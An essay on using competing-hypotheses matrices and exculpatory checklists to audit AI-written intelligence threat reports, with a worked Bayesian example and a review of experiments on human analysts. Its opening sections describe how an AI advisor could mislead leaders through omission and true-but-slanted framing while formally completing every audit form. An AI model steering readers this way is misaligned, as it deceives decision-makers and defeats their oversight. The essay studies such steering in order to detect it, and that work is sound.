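# Competing-Hypotheses Matrices and Exculpatory-Evidence Checklists as Audits of AI Threat Reporting

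## Why an accurate threat report can still mislead

Governments depend on intelligence services for threat reports, which describe another state's activity to a leader and state, or imply, how likely hostile action is. *AI and Expertise*, Martin's article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over both observation and interpretation. A military planner who cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles reads about them instead. Such delegation always involves selection, because a short report draws on a case file, meaning all the raw reporting available on the question, and much of that file never reaches the reader.

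Software now selects some of the intelligence that reaches people who make national security decisions. An AI advisor, meaning an AI system that selects, summarises or interprets intelligence for them, can produce a report in which every sentence is true but which makes an attack look more likely than the case file warrants. Human analysts can do the same, and partly for this reason intelligence services have developed structured analytic techniques, which are fixed written procedures that make an analyst's hypotheses, evidence and assumptions visible. One is the competing-hypotheses matrix, a table that sets each piece of evidence against several explanations. Another is the key assumptions check, a list of the unstated premises behind a judgment. A service could also require an exculpatory list, a section of the report that sets out the evidence against hostile intent. All three produce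 a document that an auditor can inspect, so they are obvious candidates for checking an AI advisor's work.

### AI in intelligence reporting

In a speech on 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human took part in writing it. Neither article gives the report's subject, so it is unclear whether it was a threat report in the sense above.

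In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, said that his agency already circulated products that no person had worked on, under a standard label reading "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label also shows which steps a machine performed, such as reading the image or only distributing the result. The label is useful, but it does not show whether the machine chose a representative set of facts.

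Ellis's plans go well beyond single reports. Semafor reports that the CIA intends to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against tradecraft standards, the written rules on how analysts should source and argue a judgment. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* also lists verifying findings among their tasks, and a June 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief includes testing conclusions. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

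Ellis also said that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, and that humans would keep the important decisions. This offers limited reassurance, because whoever drafts a key judgment and picks the evidence for it has already determined much of what a busy reader will think. The plan also uses the same set of tools to write drafts and check them. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis acknowledged that analysts were still working out how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled analysis.

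Adoption has sped up since then. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more closely with commercial suppliers. The CIA has reorganised its digital directorate and opened an office for corporate partners. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, planned a new AI centre as part of a reorganisation due to run from October 2026 to January 2027. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech", as quoted in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

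### False statements, omissions and framing

Suppose State B masses forces near a border, and an AI advisor reports on this to the neighbouring state's leader. The case file contains four relevant facts: State B has moved armour near the border, cancelled its officers' leave, set up field hospitals but sent them no blood stocks, and given advance notice of an exercise.

The advisor could mislead the leader with a false statement, such as that State B has called up its reservists when it has not. It could also leave out the advance notice, or mention everything but word it misleadingly. "State B has deployed field hospitals to the border" is true, but most readers will take it as a sign that State B expects casualties, even though the missing blood suggests otherwise. "State B claims to be holding an exercise" is also true, but the word "claims" encourages doubt that nothing in the file supports.

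In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these mechanisms fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. They define pragmatic distortion as technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what a listener will naturally infer. The categories overlap a little in practice. Dropping the words "without blood stocks" from a sentence about hospitals is an omission that also slants the rest of the sentence.

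In an ordinary fact-check, the checker looks up each sentence of the report in the case file and marks it as supported or unsupported. A sentence about the invented reservists fails, and the sentence about the hospitals passes because it is true. The missing notice is never checked because no sentence mentions it. To find that omission, the checker would have to go through the file item by item and decide whether each one belonged in the report, which requires a standard of relevance that a fact-check does not need. To find the slant in the sentence about the hospitals, the checker would have to predict what a reader will infer from it.

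Research on language models has the same gap, for much the same reasons. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that bear on deception. All 50 test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission. Only three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none focuses on it. A model's good scores on factual accuracy tests are therefore poor evidence of how fairly it selects facts.

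People often mislead others by actively using true statements, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls paltering. In the paper's example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate and is negotiating her offer. The recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest came for interviews. Both statements are true, but together they suggest rivals who do not exist. Paltering differs from lying by omission, in which a person stays silent and relies on the listener already holding a mistaken belief or failing to ask. A palterer creates the mistaken belief, helped by the listener's normal assumption that what a speaker says is relevant.

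Across two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was common and that many negotiators preferred it to outright lying. Palterers did about as well as liars and thought better of themselves, because what they had said was true. But the people they misled, once they found out, judged paltering about as harshly as lying. One co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced doubts about data in her other papers. On Many Co-Authors' provenance page, *Living #49*, three of the other four authors state that she helped collect data only for the second pilot study, and the fourth does not know. The main experiments therefore appear unaffected. However, they concern bargaining between people, and Rogers and colleagues only conjecture that paltering also pervades foreign affairs.

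In an older study they cite, which simulated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, buyers who did not ask a direct question never heard about the fault. People are far more likely to disclose a problem when asked directly. A required audit form is in effect a standing direct question, which is the best simple argument for having one. But people can also palter when answering a direct question, as the recruiter could if the candidate asked about her competition.

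### How much two missing facts can matter

The size of the effect depends on how strongly each fact bears on each explanation, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate it. The rule states how a probability should change in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E given H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the results.

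Suppose State B's behaviour has three possible explanations: it is preparing an attack, holding a routine exercise, or making a show of force to gain leverage. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Attack preparation | Routine exercise | Show of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Armour near the border | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Officers' leave cancelled | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
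| Field hospitals without blood stocks | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Exercise notified in advance | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Each entry below the priors is the probability of that row's fact if that column's explanation is true. The rows need not add up to one. An army preparing to attack would very probably move armour forward (0.9), but an army on exercise would also do so more often than not (0.6).

The important comparison is across a row, and the likelihood ratio expresses it as the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. For attack against exercise, the armour has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and the cancelled leave has a ratio of 2, so both mildly favour attack. The hospitals without blood have a ratio of about 0.22, so they favour exercise by a factor of 4.5, and the advance notice favours exercise by a factor of 3. A fact with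 a ratio of 1, even a dramatic one, would not change the comparison.

To combine the facts, we assume they are independent given each hypothesis, so that once we know which explanation is true, learning one fact does not help us predict the others. Real evidence often violates this assumption. A single order might both move the armour and cancel the leave, and an analyst who multiplied the two likelihoods would count that order twice. If the assumption holds, we can multiply the likelihoods. For attack, all four facts give 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00216. The same calculation gives 0.1458 for the exercise and 0.0256 for the show of force. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the probabilities.

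| | All four facts | Armour and leave only |
|---|---|---|
| Attack preparation | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Routine exercise | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Show of force | 14.7% | 27.0% |

Given the whole file, the probability of an attack falls from its prior of 5% to 1.2%. A leader whose report mentions only the armour and the leave should put it at 12.2%, about ten times as high. Every sentence in that report is true, and the leader reasons correctly from it.

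A two-fact report can mislead because of which facts it includes, not because it is short. Four facts allow six different two-fact reports, and five of them give a probability of attack between 0.4% and 3.7%. A report on the armour and the hospitals, for example, gives 1.7%, very close to the answer from the full file. Only the report on the armour and the cancelled leave gives a probability above 10%. Adding the hospitals to that report would lower the figure to 3.1%, and adding the advance notice instead would lower it to 5.3%.

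The 12.2% figure also assumes a careful reader who draws no conclusion from what the report leaves out. Many readers would assume that a competent advisor would have mentioned an advance notice if there had been one. Someone who takes the silence to mean that State B gave no notice should use the likelihoods of no notice, which are 0.7 for attack, 0.1 for exercise and 0.6 for show of force. The probability of attack then rises to 27.6%. Rogers and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which listeners are misled partly because they reasonably expect the speaker to be relevant.

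### When the omission changes a decision

A wrong probability does harm when it leads to a different action. Suppose the leader can either order a military alert or do nothing, and a missed attack would do nine times as much harm as a needless alert. Let the harm of a needless alert be 1 and the probability of attack be p. Doing nothing has an expected harm of 9p. Ordering the alert has an expected harm of 1 − p, because the alert is needless if no attack is coming. The alert is the better choice when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10%.

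With the whole case file, the leader is far below this threshold and should do nothing. The omission in the shorter report is enough by itself to put the leader above the threshold, so the leader should order the alert.

The result depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a needless alert. If it were only five times as bad, the threshold would be about 17%, and the leader would not order an alert on either report. If it were a hundred times as bad, the threshold would be just under 1%, and even the full file would justify an alert. The omission changes the decision across a wide range of ratios, from roughly 7 to 79, but the practical damage from a slanted report still depends partly on the leader who receives it. The model also assumes that the harm from an alert is fixed. If State B's generals might respond to the alert with preparations of their own, the harm is greater and the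 threshold is higher.

### What required forms would have to catch

Steering means moving a reader's judgment away from what the whole case file supports, by selection, emphasis or wording. In the State B case, it moves the judgment from 1.2% to 12.2%, and a real reader sees only the second number, if any number at all. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief observes that the finished document leaves out the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed. The structured techniques would give the reader some of that material. An exculpatory list, honestly completed, would have to mention the advance notice and the missing blood. A matrix with a column for "routine exercise" would at least prompt the question of what an exercise would look like.

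Anyone who audits an AI advisor this way needs to know whether the required forms can expose a report like the shorter one about State B, and whether an advisor could complete every form correctly and still steer the reader. Formal compliance means meeting every written requirement of an audit, and it may or may not serve the purpose of those requirements.

Neither question presupposes that the advisor has a plan. An AI system might leave out the advance notice because an alert would serve an aim it is pursuing, or because its training favoured urgent, confident warnings over dull ones. It might also be following a cue from the user, such as an official's question about how soon State B would be ready to strike. Systems trained on human approval tend to agree with their users, a habit known as sycophancy. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a chatbot that overstates the evidence for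 a food supplement: missing knowledge, a trained habit of agreement and a goal of keeping the user engaged can each produce the same sentence.

They argue that researchers need evidence beyond the output to tell these causes apart, such as whether the behaviour changes when the incentives change, what the model's intermediate reasoning contains, or what its internal activity represents. A completed matrix or exculpatory list contains none of this evidence. The form and the 12.2% on which the leader acts look the same whether the slant came from an aim, from training or from the user.

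## How the competing-hypotheses matrix works and what its score means

The competing-hypotheses matrix is the central part of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a procedure Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) dates the procedure to the mid- to late 1970s. The standard account is a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Most of the book applies findings from cognitive psychology to the judgments analysts make from incomplete and ambiguous information.

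Heuer wanted to counter satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst who suspects an attack looks for reporting that fits an attack, finds plenty, and stops looking. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains that most of that reporting usually fits other explanations too, but the analyst never checks. Telling analysts to keep an open mind does not solve this, because few people can track in their heads how every fact bears on three to seven hypotheses. ACH has analysts record those comparisons on paper.

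### The eight steps

1. The analyst starts with a question, such as what State B is doing at the border, and turns it into a list of hypotheses. Heuer recommends brainstorming in a group with varied backgrounds, since people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He sets no correct number but warns that more than seven may be unmanageable. Analysts should drop a hypothesis only when there is positive evidence against it. If State B had announced an exercise as cover for an attack, and had done it well, signs of the deception would be scarce.

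2. From the hypotheses and the case file, the analyst draws up a list of evidence and arguments. Heuer defines evidence broadly, so the list includes the analyst's own assumptions about the other state's goals and habits. It also includes things that have not happened. His example is a military attack, where the preparations an adversary has not made may reveal more than those it has. State B's missing blood stocks are evidence of this kind.

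3. The two lists become a table, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. The completed table shows the diagnosticity of each item, meaning how well it separates the hypotheses. A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but has little diagnosticity for which illness it is.

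4. The analyst then edits the table. This can mean rewording or merging hypotheses, adding a factor that has been influencing the analyst's thinking, and deleting items with no diagnosticity. Heuer tells analysts to keep the deleted items in a separate list as a record of what they considered.

5. Reading down the columns of the edited table, the analyst produces a tentative ranking. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Pluses count for much less, because an analyst can easily compile a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis.

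6. The analyst picks out the few items that drive the ranking and asks what would follow if each were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. The output is a list of points to recheck, if necessary in the original sources. State B's advance notice would belong on it, because State B itself supplied the notice.

7. The ranking becomes a report that gives the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and explains why the analyst rejected the less likely ones. Heuer observes that "probably" can mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance, which leaves a lot of room for the alternatives.

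8. Finally, the analyst lists future events that would change the ranking. For State B, the arrival of blood supplies at the field hospitals would be an obvious entry.

### Scoring the State B case

Heuer's chapter prescribes no numerical score. Analysts may use pluses and minuses, letters or short notes, and he says counting the minuses gives only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest. Numbers became more prominent with software such as the Java program described in *The ACH Program*. Its developers designed it with Heuer under a research contract for US intelligence agencies. The program converts the analyst's ratings into numbers and calculates an inconsistency score for each hypothesis.

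In the usual five-point version, the analyst rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or not applicable. Each hypothesis's inconsistency score is the sum of only the negative ratings in its column, and the hypothesis with the score closest to zero ranks first.

ACH has no fixed rule for turning likelihoods into ratings, so the State B case needs one. Suppose a likelihood of up to 0.2 becomes −2, up to 0.4 becomes −1, up to 0.6 becomes 0, up to 0.8 becomes +1, and anything higher becomes +2. The four facts then produce this matrix.

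| | Attack preparation | Routine exercise | Show of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour near the border | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Officers' leave cancelled | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Field hospitals without blood stocks | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Exercise notified in advance | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Inconsistency score | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 1.2% | 84.0% | 14.7% |

The matrix correctly ranks the attack last, but it leaves the exercise and the show of force tied, although by Bayes' rule the exercise is almost six times as likely.

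No row has the same rating in every column, so a strict reading of the fourth step would keep all four rows. An analyst might still delete the armour row because it is inconsistent with none of the hypotheses. Deleting it would not change any score, even though the armour mildly favours an attack over an exercise. Under this scoring rule, a fact that favours one hypothesis over another affects the scores only if it is unlikely under at least one of them.

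### Why the score and Bayes' rule disagree

Most of the gap comes from the priors. Before any of the four facts was known, the exercise was 3.75 times as likely as the show of force (0.75 ÷ 0.20). The facts multiply that ratio by only about 1.5. State B's priors are far from equal, and *The 'Analysis of Competing Hypotheses' in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) notes that ACH will diverge from Bayes' rule in such cases.

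The rest comes from evidence that the score leaves out or rounds off. The advance notice is 2.25 times as likely in an exercise as in a show of force, while the cancelled leave is only 1.25 times as likely in a show of force as in an exercise. Each fact counts exactly one point against the hypothesis it disfavours, so they cancel out. If the analyst added up all the ratings, including the positive ones, the attack would score 0, the exercise 3 and the show of force 1, which would break the tie. The tie would also disappear if the analyst put the likelihood of cancelled leave in an exercise at 0.41 instead of 0.40, because that rating would then round to zero.

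The matrix would agree exactly with Bayes' rule if it used a logarithmic scale. The analyst would enter the natural logarithm of each likelihood, include a row for the logarithm of each hypothesis's prior probability, and sum each column, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

| | Attack preparation | Routine exercise | Show of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the prior | −3.00 | −0.29 | −1.61 |
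| Logarithms of the four likelihoods, summed | −3.14 | −1.64 | −2.06 |
| Total | −6.14 | −1.93 | −3.67 |

The exercise now scores 1.74 higher than the show of force, which corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1, the same as in the Bayesian calculation. This version also adds up only negative numbers, because the logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative, so Heuer's preference for counting evidence against a hypothesis is not a mistake in itself. The error comes from the five-point scale, which discards small penalties. The logarithmic scale subtracts 0.11 from a hypothesis's score for a likelihood of 0.9 and 0.51 for a likelihood of 0.6, whereas ACH subtracts nothing for either.

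A cruder repair needs no logarithms. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a forum post that presents ACH as a rough form of Bayesian comparison, enters the prior as one more row of evidence. If we convert State B's priors with the same rule as the likelihoods, the attack gets −2, the exercise +1 and the show of force −2. The totals become −5, −1 and −3, which puts the hypotheses in the right order. Heuer's second step arguably permits this, since analysts list their assumptions about a country's standard procedures there. But an analyst can complete all eight steps without adding the row.

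### Theoretical objections

The best-known omission from the matrix is the prior, meaning how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report by a committee of US behavioural and social scientists, lists this as its first objection to ACH. The committee also warns that the same evidence can have two opposite meanings. A state may put its forces on alert because it intends to attack or because it hopes to deter an attack, and an analyst who doesn't estimate the probability of the alert under each hypothesis can miss this. The State B matrix has a similar weakness, because it has no column for the hypothesis that State B fears an attack by its neighbour. The committee adds that a favoured hypothesis can look misleadingly strong in a matrix full of unlikely ones.

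More basically, ACH does not define "consistent". In the cell for armour and attack, an analyst who asks how probable the armour is given an attack gets 0.9 and enters +2. An analyst who asks how probable an attack is given the armour gets 0.069 from the priors and Bayes' rule, and enters −2 on the same scale. Some analysts may not think about probability at all and just ask whether tanks near a border look like the start of a war.

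Heuer tells analysts who want to put numbers in the cells to ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The answer is the likelihood. But he presents this question as an optional refinement, and Pope and Jøsang consider his general description compatible with either question. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* raises the same concern about the grid, although one commenter replies that people's intuitive sense of compatibility is closer to the likelihood. That seems plausible for a simple case, but an auditor comparing ratings from several analysts or AI advisors needs to know that they all answered the same question.

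Confusing the two questions can produce serious errors. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elässer, who adapted ACH to detect deception. An analyst learns that sensors have detected krypton in a Middle Eastern country and reasons that a nuclear programme is likely, because krypton suggests uranium enrichment. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and an oil-producing country has many pipelines. The analyst should have asked how likely krypton would be without enrichment.

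Critics have also questioned the emphasis on disproof, which comes from the philosophy of science, particularly Karl Popper's argument that observations can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but few single facts could refute a claim about a single situation, such as "State B is preparing an attack." Even the missing blood stocks have a 20% chance of occurring if an attack is coming. Heuer acknowledged that the scientific method could not fully apply to intuitive judgment, but he also wrote that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. A hypothesis may also have few minuses only because nobody has looked for evidence against it.

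The score also treats each row as a separate piece of evidence. If the missing blood stocks appear in two rows, once from an informant and once from a supplier's records, the attack's score falls from −3 to −5. The second source makes the report more reliable, but it does not add a second fact about State B's intentions. ACH gives no rule for recognising or discounting such overlap. The Bayesian calculation for State B also assumes independence, but the assumption is explicit and an analyst can replace it.

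### A critique from the CIA's own journal

In September 2025 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published a broader attack on Heuer's approach. In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, Niemoczynski (2025) argues that Heuer misunderstood intelligence analysis by treating it as a psychological problem, an approach he calls "psychologism". Niemoczynski holds that an analyst's job is to produce knowledge, so the essential question is whether the evidence justifies the conclusion, and advice about mental habits cannot answer that.

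He is right that removing bias is not enough. An unbiased analyst who followed the ACH scoring rule would still have given the exercise and the show of force the same score. But even a perfect rule of inference will not help an analyst who never thinks of the correct hypothesis. Heuer's first two steps address that failure, which a theory of justification alone does not address.

Niemoczynski proposes replacing ACH with an Abductive Hypothesis Matrix. Abduction means inferring the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. The analyst rates how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the hypothesis with the highest total wins. He illustrates the method with an invented case about whether India is testing nuclear weapons, using six items of evidence that include ambiguous seismic signals, construction at known test sites and an absence of radioactive isotopes.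 Concealed testing scores 20 points, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. When he applies ACH to the same case, the result is natural seismic activity, because only two items count against it, compared with three for each of the others.

The example is not strong evidence against ACH. Niemoczynski supplied the ratings for both methods himself, and two of his hypotheses overlap, because if the seismic activity is natural, India is not testing. He objects that ACH would dismiss concealed testing for lack of visible evidence. Heuer advises the opposite in his chapter, and also uses India as his example. Before India's 1998 tests, US intelligence had reported no indication that a test was near, and Heuer argues that a proper ACH would have included the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations. He tells analysts who are about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether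 they could realistically expect to see any.

The alternative matrix is an improvement because it counts supporting evidence, but it still has no priors, and a score for "fit" is at least as vague as one for consistency. It may also overrate hypotheses about concealment. The absence of isotopes cannot favour concealed testing over natural seismic activity, because a country that is not testing would produce no isotopes either. At best, concealment explains why the absence is only weak evidence against testing. The same applies to an analyst who thinks State B left its hospitals without blood to hide an attack.

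Niemoczynski also describes the experiment by Dhami and colleagues as the only proper empirical study of ACH, although there are others. The experiment did not find the method effective.

### The defence of ACH as an aid to thinking

Heuer never claimed that ACH was a way of calculating probabilities, though many of these objections depend on that assumption. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision", he wrote. He promised an orderly process and an audit trail, not correct answers. In his experience the procedure makes analysts less sure of their first answer and shows them how few items their judgment depends on. Two analysts who disagree about State B can also compare their matrices and find, for instance, that they differ only over how likely an army on exercise is to cancel leave.

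On this view, the tie in the State B matrix is a reason to think further. Heuer tells analysts who disagree with a matrix to look for an important factor missing from it and add that factor. An analyst who finds the exercise much more likely than the show of force would look for the reason and find that it is the prior.

This is a good defence of ACH as an aid for a conscientious analyst, but it is less helpful to an auditor. If analysts are supposed to revise the matrix until it reflects their judgment, a finished matrix that agrees with the conclusion is not independent evidence that the conclusion is right. The auditor can usefully learn from the matrix how the analyst justifies the judgment, but would be wrong to treat the inconsistency score as an independent check. Software that displays a numerical ranking makes that mistake easier to make.

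### Bayesian versions

The most direct fix is to replace the ratings with likelihoods and add priors. Intelligence services have tried this. The National Research Council cites Zlotnick's 1972 report on applying Bayes' rule to the Cuban missile crisis and Schweitzer's 1978 account of using it to continually reassess the risk of war in the Middle East. The committee rejected the idea that probability is too hard for analysts, noting that master's students in business and public health routinely learn it.

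For State B, the analyst would have to supply 14 numbers: 12 likelihoods and two priors, since the third prior follows from the others. The arithmetic is trivial, but the numbers are harder to justify. Nobody has a large sample of State B's past mobilisations, and an estimate of 0.4 may suggest more precision than the analyst has. Using a minus sign instead doesn't remove the analyst's uncertainty, though, and with a number, another person can at least change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

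If the facts are not independent, an analyst can represent the links between them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities and arrows connect it to the variables that directly affect it. An analyst who thinks that armour movements and cancelled leave tend to go together can draw an arrow from one to the other. The analyst must then estimate the probability of cancelled leave both with and without armour movements under each hypothesis, which raises the total from 14 numbers to 17, and larger models need many more.

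According to *BARD* (2020), the usual methods and software for Bayesian networks require significant training, give little guidance on how to build a model, and do not support group work. Its system combines the networks with a shared web platform and a process based on the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments separately, see one another's answers, and then revise their own. This makes the networks easier to build, but several people must estimate and discuss the probabilities.

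### Subjective logic

Pope and Jøsang keep Heuer's first two and last two steps and replace the middle four with a formal calculation. It uses subjective logic, which records how much an analyst does not know as well as what the analyst believes. An opinion about a statement has three parts, belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to one. It also has a base rate (a), the probability that the statement would have in the absence of evidence. The expected probability is

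b + a × u

With a belief (b) of 0.7, a disbelief (d) of 0.1, an uncertainty (u) of 0.2 and a base rate (a) of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.8. Two analysts can both give a probability of 50% even though one has strong evidence on both sides (b = 0.5, d = 0.5, u = 0) and the other has no evidence at all (u = 1, a = 0.5). Recording the values separately preserves this difference, which is lost in an ordinary probability.

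The method requires hypotheses that cover every possibility without overlapping. For each pairing of a hypothesis with an item of evidence, the analyst makes two judgments instead of one, and the form of the question depends on the type of evidence. If the evidence is a sign of what State B is doing, such as field hospitals without blood, the analyst estimates how likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If the evidence might change what State B does, such as a public warning from the neighbouring leader, the analyst estimates how likely the hypothesis is with the warning and without it. Pope and Jøsang use President Kennedy's warning against placing missiles in Cuba to show the danger of confusing the two types. An analyst who treats the warning as a sign may conclude that missiles are on their way, although Kennedy issued it to keep them out.

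The user also estimates how likely each item of evidence is to be true. Software then calculates the likelihood of each hypothesis and a diagnosticity between 0 and 1 for each item. This removes a judgment that ACH leaves to the analyst, but the calculation still combines the items as independent opinions.

The treatment of base rates is more questionable. For events that can happen only once, Pope and Jøsang strongly discourage unequal base rates, which they believe would bias the model. With three hypotheses, each would start at one third. With equal priors, the ordinary Bayesian calculation for State B gives the attack a probability of 11.8% after all four facts, instead of 1.2%, which is enough to justify the leader's alert. Subjective logic combines evidence differently and would not give exactly this figure, but the problem remains. Pope and Jøsang answer that an analyst who thinks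 attacks are rare should enter the reasons as evidence, where others can inspect them. This is sensible, but it depends on the analyst remembering to do it.

### Argument mapping

Argument mapping, by contrast, aims to show the reasoning that a single rating in a matrix does not show. *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* (Johansson, 2024) describes a tree with one main claim at the top and the arguments for and against it below, each with its own supporting premises. The analyst then judges how relevant and credible each argument is. Tim van Gelder, one of the method's best-known advocates, has promoted it with dedicated software, as have others.

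In the State B matrix, the entry for field hospitals and attack contains only the score −2. A map would show the argument that because the hospitals have no blood stocks, State B is probably not preparing an attack. It would also show the connecting premise, that an army expecting casualties would stock its hospitals well in advance. A reader who knows that State B can fly in blood within hours would then see where the argument is weak.

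In return, the analyst has to write out premises that usually go unstated and assess each one. Johansson recommends one main claim per map for clarity, so comparing three explanations would take three maps. She also warns that putting numbers on every box can produce misleading results. She advises doing ACH or a Bayesian analysis first to find the hypotheses worth mapping.

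## What experiments on human analysts found

ACH became standard practice after very little testing. A 2004 US law, passed after the September 2001 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, required analysts to use structured techniques. A 2009 US government manual described ACH as highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence. Controlled experiments have mostly found little or no benefit, although some were too small to support firm conclusions.

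### Early studies

Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, compared ACH with less formal methods in a January 2000 paper. According to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one of his problems but not the other, and both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence. These results are more mixed than Folker's conclusion, as reported in a note by the Federation of American Scientists, that ACH had significant advantages.

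Paul Lehner and his colleagues published their own experiment in a journal in 2008. It used the April 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, which nobody has conclusively explained. The crew may have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction may have caused a spark, or the gun captain may have hidden an incendiary device. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. After each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations. Twelve participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the other twelve rated the evidence only at the end.

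The researchers tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They measured how strongly participants' confidence in an explanation after one round correlated with how much they thought the next round's evidence supported it. Among people with no analytic experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The encouraging result therefore comes from 12 people, only five of whom were in the comparison group, and ACH had no measurable effect on the professionals it was designed for.

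Cheikes and colleagues also found that participants showed bias mainly in how strongly they rated evidence, for example by giving +2 to evidence for a favourite explanation and +1 to comparable evidence for a rival. Participants contradicted the plus or minus that the researchers had assigned in only 14 of 984 ratings of clearly relevant items. An auditor who checked only whether each plus and minus was defensible would have missed most of the bias.

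Another 2008 study, by Convertino and colleagues, had a small sample and no control group, so it can't show whether ACH made a difference.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The experiment by Dhami and colleagues, which Niemoczynski discusses, is the most informative test on working analysts. It tested 50 UK intelligence analysts on a training course, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months. The researchers randomly chose half to take the course's ACH training and then do the task by following the eight steps. The other half did the task before the training, using any method they liked.

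The analysts had to judge which of four tribes, two hostile and two friendly, a detainee from a fictional region belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these characteristics the detainee had. From this information, the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

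| | Acanda (hostile) | Bango (friendly) | Conda (hostile) | Dengo (friendly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability given all the evidence | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The evidence raises the probability that the detainee is hostile from 35% to 54% and changes the most likely tribe from Dengo to Conda.

Analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for those who did not. Random numbers would have missed by 33. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The confidence interval runs from a 2-point reduction in error with ACH to an 11-point increase. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit on this task unlikely, though it doesn't prove that ACH does harm.

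The probabilities for the four tribes should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it, although this difference could also be due to chance. When the same analysts gave probabilities for just "hostile" and "friendly", the totals were close to 100% in both groups. People often give a possibility more weight when someone splits it into parts, and nothing in ACH checks for this.

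Because ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, the researchers also compared each analyst's ranking of the tribes with the correct ranking. The correlation averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it. Both are poor, and the difference is not significant.

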